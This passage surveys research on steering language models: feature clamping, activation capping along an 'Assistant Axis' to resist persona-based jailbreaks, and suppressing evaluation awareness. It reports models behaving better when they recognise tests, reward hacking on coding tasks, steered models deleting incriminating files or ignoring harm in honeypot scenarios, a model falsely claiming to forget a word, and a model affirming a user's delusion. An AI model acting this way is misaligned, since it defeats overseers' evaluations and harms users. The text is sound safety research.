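The later layers then continue from (4, 11). Without the fourth step, the model would lose whatever the autoencoder missed on every token, and its behaviour might change for reasons unrelated to the bridge.

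The final result equals the original activation plus 10 times the bridge direction. In general, if *c* is the chosen value, clamping computes:

*x′* = *x* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

Clamping is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on the input. If the text already mentions the bridge and the activation is (4, 2), the feature has a value of 1, so clamping adds only 9 and again gives (4, 11).

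Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature was clamped to ten times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the range of values seen in ordinary text to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas clamping raises only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

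Clamping other features also changed the model's behavior. When the researchers clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. Clamping a feature for scam emails made the model write one, which it would normally refuse to do.

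The team also compared feature steering with contrastive vectors in seven cases where feature steering had worked, building each vector from one or two examples. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. This choice of cases favours features, and the researchers note that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

### Effects on social bias

These demonstrations relied on selected prompts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) used standard tests to evaluate 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. If the strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the earlier paper, the setting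 that made Claude identify as a bridge was well outside that range.

Within this range, many features had the expected effects. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Raising a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47 points.

Other effects were harder to foresee. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it did not appear to be active in text about immigration. A feature about immigration increased that share by only 3.9 points.

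In the most encouraging result, raising either of two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias in the test. Steering the multiple-perspectives feature at a strength of 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%, however.

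The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates are noisy because they are based on only ten sampled answers per question. In a limited comparison on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts designed to shift the model's views also affected topics they did not target, much as feature steering did.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning beat autoencoder features, tested whether a method could bring a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. An answer that praised the bridge but ignored the question would score zero. Prompting scored about 0.9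 on average and autoencoder features about 0.2. Even a simple difference between average activations did slightly better than the features.

In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, the Hugging Face user dlouapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", but its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the tower appeared in the business ideas, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish. Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic had used five to ten times its feature's maximum activation, which for the Eiffel Tower feature would have been about 24 to 48, so it is not obvious how to reconcile the two results.

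At the best single strength, the average ratings were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.0, but the harmonic means of the individual answers averaged only about 0.45, so many answers must have failed on at least one criterion, and not always the same one. In later tests, clamping worked better than adding a fixed vector, and using several Eiffel Tower features helped little. A direct instruction in the prompt still did better than any of these methods.

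In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a model loses when it is steered while solving a problem. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a description of a behaviour, generates examples with and without it, and selects features and values to produce that behaviour. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects while adopting each of 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic. Another model rated how well each answer matched the style and how coherent it was, each out of 5.

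| Model and method | Match to style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

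Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, an advantage one would not expect from AxBench. But it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the larger one's by 13. Accuracy fell most for styles that a model would not normally use on an exam question. When Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, though such answers also tended to be incoherent.

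The results cover one tool and the strengths it chose, so feature steering may do less harm with other tools or strengths. Goodfire had argued in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that programming with features could be much more powerful than prompting and fine-tuning alone. In February 2026 it announced that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo interface and API. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had earlier found similar harm from turning up refusal features, which lowered a model's benchmark scores even on safe questions that had nothing to do with refusal.

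Jørgensen and Hansen reported the most favourable later result for features, bringing them close to LoRA on AxBench. They relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Random features with their usual labels scored about as poorly as before.

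However, the concepts differed from those in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, perhaps because their labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from the features that best matched some tag, whereas a developer usually starts from a concept, and the dictionary may contain no good feature for it. Prompting still did better overall, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

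### Why a label may not predict the effect

A feature's label describes when the encoder makes it active. Turning the feature up uses the decoder's direction, and the label may reveal little about how that direction affects later layers. The training loss rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require a feature to have a particular effect on the output. A feature may have no function at all, as Templeton and colleagues point out, and the same is true of information that a probe finds.

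How active a feature is can be only loosely related to how much it affects the output. On two prompts, the researchers compared each feature's activity with how much the output changed when they ablated it, and found a correlation of only 0.12. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate a feature's influence on the next token, had a correlation of about 0.81 with the same effects. These figures come from removing active features, so they are only indirect evidence about raising inactive ones.

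Even an accurate label can leave out the direction of a feature's effect. A feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might make a model more careful about bias, or it might make gender more prominent in its answers. Anthropic suggests the second possibility as one explanation for the higher bias score. Few people would have predicted that turning up a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas would make Claude more honest. When Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. With that feature turned up, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

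Overlap between directions is another reason. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a model started refusing at a much lower steering strength when the feature had many close neighbours in the dictionary than when it was isolated. This is plausibly because pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours.

Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and they proposed scoring features by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen used that score as a filter, but it improved their results only modestly. Features they had chosen without it, based only on activity on tagged posts, still steered surprisingly well. This suggests that some of the gap between labels and effects comes from careless labelling rather than the features themselves. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025)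 nevertheless found a substantial gap between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering, across several models and types of autoencoder.

Steering a feature can also have side effects, even when it strongly changes the intended output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested whether researchers can predict these side effects from properties measured without steering, such as a feature's direction and which other features tend to be active with it. It considered effects that change from one context to another and effects that spread to many other features. Screening features this way reduced side effects in new contexts, but which kind it reduced depended on the model.

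## Keeping activations within a range along the Assistant Axis

Clamping the bridge feature changed Claude's activations on nearly every token, whatever the topic. Activation capping is more selective, changing an activation only when its projection onto a chosen direction leaves a permitted range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in character. Developers train these models to play a helpful AI assistant, but the models have also learned from their training text to imitate many other characters. In some conversations a model slips out of the assistant role and behaves in strange or harmful ways, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They looked for a direction that showed how far a model had drifted, then used it to limit the drift.

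### Building the axis from 275 characters

The team studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five versions of an instruction telling the model to play it. The team combined each version with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

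Another model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. The team discarded answers that ignored the role and averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model acting as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

*v* = mean(activations as the default Assistant) − mean(vectors of fully adopted roles)

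This is the same kind of subtraction as in contrastive activation addition, except that the second average covers hundreds of characters instead of one unwanted behaviour. A high projection onto *v* means the model's activations resemble those of the default Assistant.

A second analysis supports the choice of direction. Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant, which they had left out of the analysis, lay almost at the evaluator and consultant end of this component but nearer the middle of the others. This component's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They still recommend using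 the difference between averages, because the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles in another model, Llama 3.1 70B.

Part of the axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The team steered two base models, which had only learned to continue text, towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting.

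### Conversations that cause drift

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play human users. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic, and conversations lasted up to 15 turns. The models being tested mostly stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI and self-awareness. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

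Where the model's next answer fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on the slow build-up that the word "drift" suggests. From that message's content alone, the team could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

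Models further from the Assistant end of the axis are more likely to give harmful answers, but distance doesn't directly measure harm. The team gave models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Models complied more often when their first answer was further from the Assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Those near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Compliance varied widely among more distant characters. For example, "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel", although both are about equally far from the Assistant.

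Short coding chats may also understate how much models drift during coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long sessions with coding agents, including one of 1,242 turns, and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models. It measured drift by the style of the models' answers to test questions, so its results do not show whether the models' activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

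### The capping rule

Activation capping replaces the activation *h* at a given layer as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of *h* onto it. The threshold τ is the lowest projection allowed.

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 3. The activation (2, 5) has a projection of 2 onto *v*, which is 1 below the threshold. The minimum of −1 and 0 is −1, and subtracting −1 times *v* gives (3, 5). The activation (4, 5) has a projection of 4, which is 1 above the threshold. The minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, so the activation does not change.

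Despite its name, this cap sets a lower limit on the projection and no upper limit. Lu and colleagues explain this in a footnote and add that replacing "min" with "max" in the formula would set an upper limit instead. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) use clearer terms in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, calling a lower limit a floor and an upper limit a cap.

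The difference from constant steering and from clamping shows up when the same three activations go through each edit.

| Original activation | Constant steering, adding 1 | Clamping to 3 | Capping with a minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 5) | (4, 5) |
| (2, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| (−1, 5) | (0, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

Constant steering pushes the first activation further towards the Assistant, although it needed no correction, and pushes the third too little. Clamping pulls the first back. Capping leaves the first unchanged and pushes the third more than the second. Lu and colleagues found that constant steering towards the Assistant also reduced harmful answers, but Anthropic's summary of the research explains that it risks harming a model's abilities.

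### Choosing the threshold and layers

The team had to decide how low the projection could fall and where in the network to enforce the limit. For the limit, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of the answers they had used to map the characters. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. It is stricter than it may sound, because it was close to the default Assistant's average projection. Since individual activations vary around that average, the limit probably also corrects many tokens in ordinary answers, if only slightly.

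Capping a single layer had too little effect, plausibly because every later block can add something to the residual stream that lowers the projection again. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These layers are later than the ones where Raj found contrastive vectors most effective.

### Fewer harmful answers at little measured cost

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful, and then ask for that help. The prompts covered 44 categories of harm. Without any intervention, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When asked the same questions without the character, they gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

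To measure the cost, the team used four benchmarks:

- IFEval, for following instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, for general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8k, for school mathematics (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, for emotional intelligence (171 problems)

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills.

The paper reports that capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the benchmarks. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50% and does not explain the difference. Both figures are relative to the rate without capping, and many of the attacks still worked. For example, if a model gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts without capping, a 60% reduction would lower that to 32%, and a 50% reduction would lower it to 40%.

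The team also chose the setting that scored best on these same tests, which tends to make the results look a little better than they would on new prompts. They then checked the setting on individual conversations by replaying the user's messages to a capped model.

In one of these, a simulated user talked to Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept insisting that something more was happening, and Qwen's projection onto the Assistant Axis fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It then called the user a pioneer. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way, did not endorse the user's theory and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

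The replay shows that capping can change the model's answers to a fixed series of messages, but not how the conversation would have developed, because the user wrote the later messages in reply to the uncapped model. If the model had been more cautious early on, the user might have calmed down or pushed harder.

### An English threshold in other languages

The team built the axis and chose the threshold using English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the construction in 31 languages with the same Qwen model. It used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated from English.

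The cosine similarity between the English axis and another language's axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random variation explains only a small part of the gap, since the axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Similarity tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. It averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. Chinese has plenty of text, but its axis was the least similar to the English one among the widely used languages in the study.

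The position of the default Assistant matters even more for capping. For each language, Yoo and colleagues averaged the model's activations when it answered as itself, then projected the average onto the English axis at the layers Lu and colleagues had capped. Only the English average was above the English threshold. Of the other 30, those for languages with less text generally fell further below it.

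An English cap would therefore intervene in conversations in these languages even when the model was behaving normally. If the threshold were 3 and the default projection were 4 in English, 2.5 in a second language and 1 in a third, a request for a recipe would typically get no correction in English, a push of 0.5 in the second language and a push of 2 in the third. Capping would then work much like constant steering, with a strength that depends on the user's language. The push would also be less well aimed. Going by the similarity at the middle layer, a step of length 1 along the English axis is a step of only 0.378 along the Swahili one, although the gap between languages narrows in later layers.

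Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not run the cap in other languages, so its effect on answer quality is unknown. The extra push might make the model safer, since models are easier to jailbreak in languages with less training text. In a separate test, the team steered the model in nine languages while giving it a jailbreak prompt to play an amoral character. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%.

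The choice of axis made little difference in that test. When the team steered the model away from the Assistant, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than the English axis. When they steered towards the Assistant, the own-language axis did better at every strength, but only one difference, of 1.8 points, was statistically significant. This suggests that a developer using capping in many languages should first set a separate threshold for each, and that building a separate axis for each would probably add less. The findings are uncertain mainly because no native speakers checked the translations, language models judged the answers, and most of the detailed results come from Qwen, although the broad pattern also appeared in Gemma and Llama.

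### Untested models and simulated users

None of the three models in the original study was a frontier model or a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. The study also included no reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Qwen can reason this way, but the team switched that mode off. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the models people commonly use may represent the Assistant differently.

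Meek and colleagues have since used capping on a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what the developers intended. Some tests in their coding tasks were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing in special answers for those tests. They built a direction from sentences in which the model decided to cheat and sentences in which it declined to, then set a maximum on the activations' projection onto that direction. They report that capping significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability, and that it disturbed the activations less than constant steering did. This is good evidence that capping can work in newer models, but it does not show that they have a similar Assistant Axis.

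Another weakness is that the users were simulated. Three different models played the users, and people inspected the transcripts, but real people in distress may write differently, and their conversations may last much longer than 15 turns. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with human participants.

### What a single direction leaves out

Lu and colleagues also call their assumption that the Assistant persona corresponds to one linear direction "likely flawed". Their data support this doubt, since it took between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variation among the role vectors.

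Later work on smaller models agrees. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates that activations for different personas lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) finds that information about a persona is spread over about ten dimensions, but makes no claim about how this affects behaviour.

Capping can work even if a persona has many dimensions, as long as one of them tracks the risk well enough. But it corrects only that dimension. In the worked example, the second number would stay at 5 even if it represented the difference between an angel and a demon. Some harmful behaviour may also leave the projection above the threshold, and then capping would do nothing.

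### Stability and expressiveness

A model that always stays close to a professional assistant persona might write duller fiction. Lu and colleagues did not compare creative writing with and without capping, and none of their four benchmarks measures it, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that capping could interfere with creative writing. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, and Gemma drifted somewhat in the writing conversations. Capping would be more likely to intervene in such cases, even though the writer has asked for this kind of change. The traits furthest from the Assistant end in Qwen included "dramatic" and "enigmatic", which a novelist may well want. Steering the base version of Llama 3.1 towards the Assistant also made it describe itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded.

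OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, describes a similar trade-off in GPT-4o. The researchers found an autoencoder feature that was most active at the start of the assistant's replies. GPT-5 described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the researchers turned the feature up and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when they turned it down. But they made the same adjustment at every token, so capping could well have a milder effect.

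Other results suggest that capping may do little harm to writing and role-play. Llama stayed closest to the Assistant in writing conversations, so capping would change its activations less often there. Qwen could still play a role when capped. In another replayed conversation, the user told it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. It accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

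## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers also steer models to check the results of safety tests. A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would with real users, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model sometimes mentions it in its answer or chain of thought, but can also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

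Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Some developers instead look for directions in the model's activations that correlate with recognising a test, subtract them, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, they suspect that the original result overstated how well it behaves.

### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

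Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, describes a test using 100 "honeypots". These are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of its answers.

To find the relevant directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They then compared the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On tests of misbehaviour, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several for fake or fictional content. The researchers selected four features this way, including "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". They found six more by less systematic methods, including one for living in a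 simulation or dream.

Another four directions were each the difference between the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

The researchers then subtracted the directions one at a time, at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, looking for large effects without garbled text, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. As a control, they steered with ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

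| Test | Answers mentioning a test, no steering | Misbehaviour, no steering | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All fourteen directions reduced mentions of testing on the honeypots. Most produced misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of cases or in none. The random features reduced mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. The highest misbehaviour rate, 8–9%, is the top result of fourteen on only 100 prompts, so it probably overstates that direction's effect a little.

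Even then, the steered model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in other ways.

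The team repeated the experiment on 50 longer scenarios in which another model simulated the user and the environment. Suppressing some of the directions again made behaviour worse, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, it managed a mine and kept production going after learning that the runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, the model had called the scenario a test and refused to take part.

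### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic repeated the method for Claude Opus 4.5 and then for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression in the later model led to "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model), and had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports a similar pattern from the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided not to release generally. Suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

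Awareness has continued to rise since then. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness that affected a concrete choice, and found it in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

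### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Nobody knows how a commercial model would have behaved if it had not noticed the test. Researchers can get around this with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the property they want to study. In 2025, Hua and colleagues built one that added type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues' description of that study, steering the model towards deployment made it behave less like it did during evaluations.

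Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in words. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that do this. Further training on edited examples then removed most of its reasoning about tests. The researchers therefore know that the symbol should not appear in deployment.

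The team compared two ways of removing the symbol. They either added a statement about the situation to the system prompt or, following Hua and colleagues, steered the model with a vector built from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is not an evaluation | Told it is in deployment | Steered towards deployment |
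|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Steering worked better than telling the model that it was in deployment, but much worse than telling it that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the two statements had different effects because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Prompting also raised the rate more than steering did. On the harmful requests, telling the model that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, compared with 40.8% for steering.

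Steering was weakest on the exam questions, which the model almost always recognised as a test. An auditor who relied on steering would wrongly conclude that, in ordinary use, the model uses the symbol in about nine out of ten answers to such questions. But prompting may look better here than it would in a safety audit, because this model learned a rule about evaluations and the prompt states directly whether the rule applies. Another model might take "this is not an evaluation" as a sign that it is being evaluated.

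The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where Qwen had flagged a possible test of its intentions (−0.09), which is the kind of awareness that matters for honeypots.

### Whether noticing the test caused the good behaviour

The inference from these audits requires that subtracting the direction weakens the model's recognition of the test, and that this weaker recognition makes its behaviour worse. If both hold, the model was behaving well at least partly because it noticed the test. But steering could also make behaviour worse by damaging the model, by removing a general sense of caution, or by stopping it from writing about tests while it still recognised them.

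The random features disturbed the model without causing misbehaviour, which is good evidence that damage is not the whole explanation. They are a weaker control for the vectors made from contrasting prompts, because those vectors varied in length and did not match the random features. The transcripts give mixed evidence about damage. In one, the steered model trained on forbidden user data while explaining that this broke the rules, so it had not forgotten them. In another, it deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic says could reflect somewhat degraded reasoning.

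Evidence gathered without steering also suggests that damage does not fully explain the effect of steering. The researchers collected 1,000 honeypot answers from the early version of the model. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the first four features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would behave well. These features therefore explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

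A loss of caution is harder to rule out. Features for suspicious content could help a model notice fraud as well as tests, and on the honeypots a feature for refusal and cautious language had grown almost as much during training as the one for fake content. Anthropic considers it less likely that caution is mixed in with test awareness, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to represent ethics. But a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes weakened safety under steering to vectors that overlap with a direction for refusal.

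In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for the MLP neurons whose activations differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the chain of thought. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activation in the rest of the chain of thought. Doing this to 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of testing without reducing accuracy on general benchmarks.

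The edit also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it didn't mention a test with or without the edit. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%.

To separate caution from awareness, the team repeated the edit without letting it change the output along a refusal direction they had found. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a block's output and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they applied:

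Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · *r*)*r*

Suppose the first number in the residual stream represents recognition of a test and the second represents refusal. If the original edit changes the stream by (−2, −3), the corrected edit changes it by (−2, 0). If the model then refuses requests that it didn't refuse under the original edit, the change to the second number must have suppressed those refusals.

About half of the lost refusal (48% to 57%) returned. The disappearance of text about testing explained at most 4% to 10%. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unstated recognition of being tested or from other internal changes. Lost caution may account for more than half of the lost refusal, because one direction does not capture everything that drives refusal.

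These figures come from one model and concern refusal, so they do not apply directly to Claude's honeypot tests. But a loss of caution would also fit the results in Anthropic's system cards, where suppressing test awareness mainly increased cooperation with harmful requests and left deception and power-seeking largely unchanged.

Steering may also suppress talk about tests more than recognition of them. Anthropic found something like this in Opus 4.6, where suppression reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on silent awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found only a weak link between recognizing tests and mentioning them in six open models. A direction that separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test on a given prompt, with correlations below 0.19.

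Even if steering removed only a model's talk of being tested, its behaviour might get worse, because its answer depends on its earlier reasoning. But Feng and colleagues found that missing text had only a small effect, so this is unlikely to explain most of the lost refusal in QwQ. Donnelly and colleagues also showed that a vector can affect more than talk, since theirs changed how often the § appeared in a model that rarely discussed tests.

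Researchers still lack a reliable way to check whether a model still recognizes a test without saying so. Feng and colleagues tested for this with a probe, whose reading before the model began to reason fell by 1.98, but holding random neurons also lowered it by 1.07. In the model organism, the vector that steered best could not predict when the symbol would appear. Its median score just before the model began to reason was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance.

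### From the steered model to real users

The rate of misbehaviour in the steered model is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because incomplete suppression makes it too low and any loss of caution caused by steering makes it too high. Anthropic also raised the concern that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppression would remove a protection that the deployed model has when real users make harmful requests.

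Finding no change after suppressing awareness is also ambiguous. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while steering towards awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. There may have been little awareness to suppress, since words associated with it appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered answers. Awareness also may not always improve behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models are more likely to comply with a harmful request when they treat it as a test of their capabilities.

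Evidence can also come from comparing how a model behaves in tests it can recognise and in situations it cannot recognise as tests. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for that model's better results, because the model also improved on tests of situations that could easily arise in deployment.

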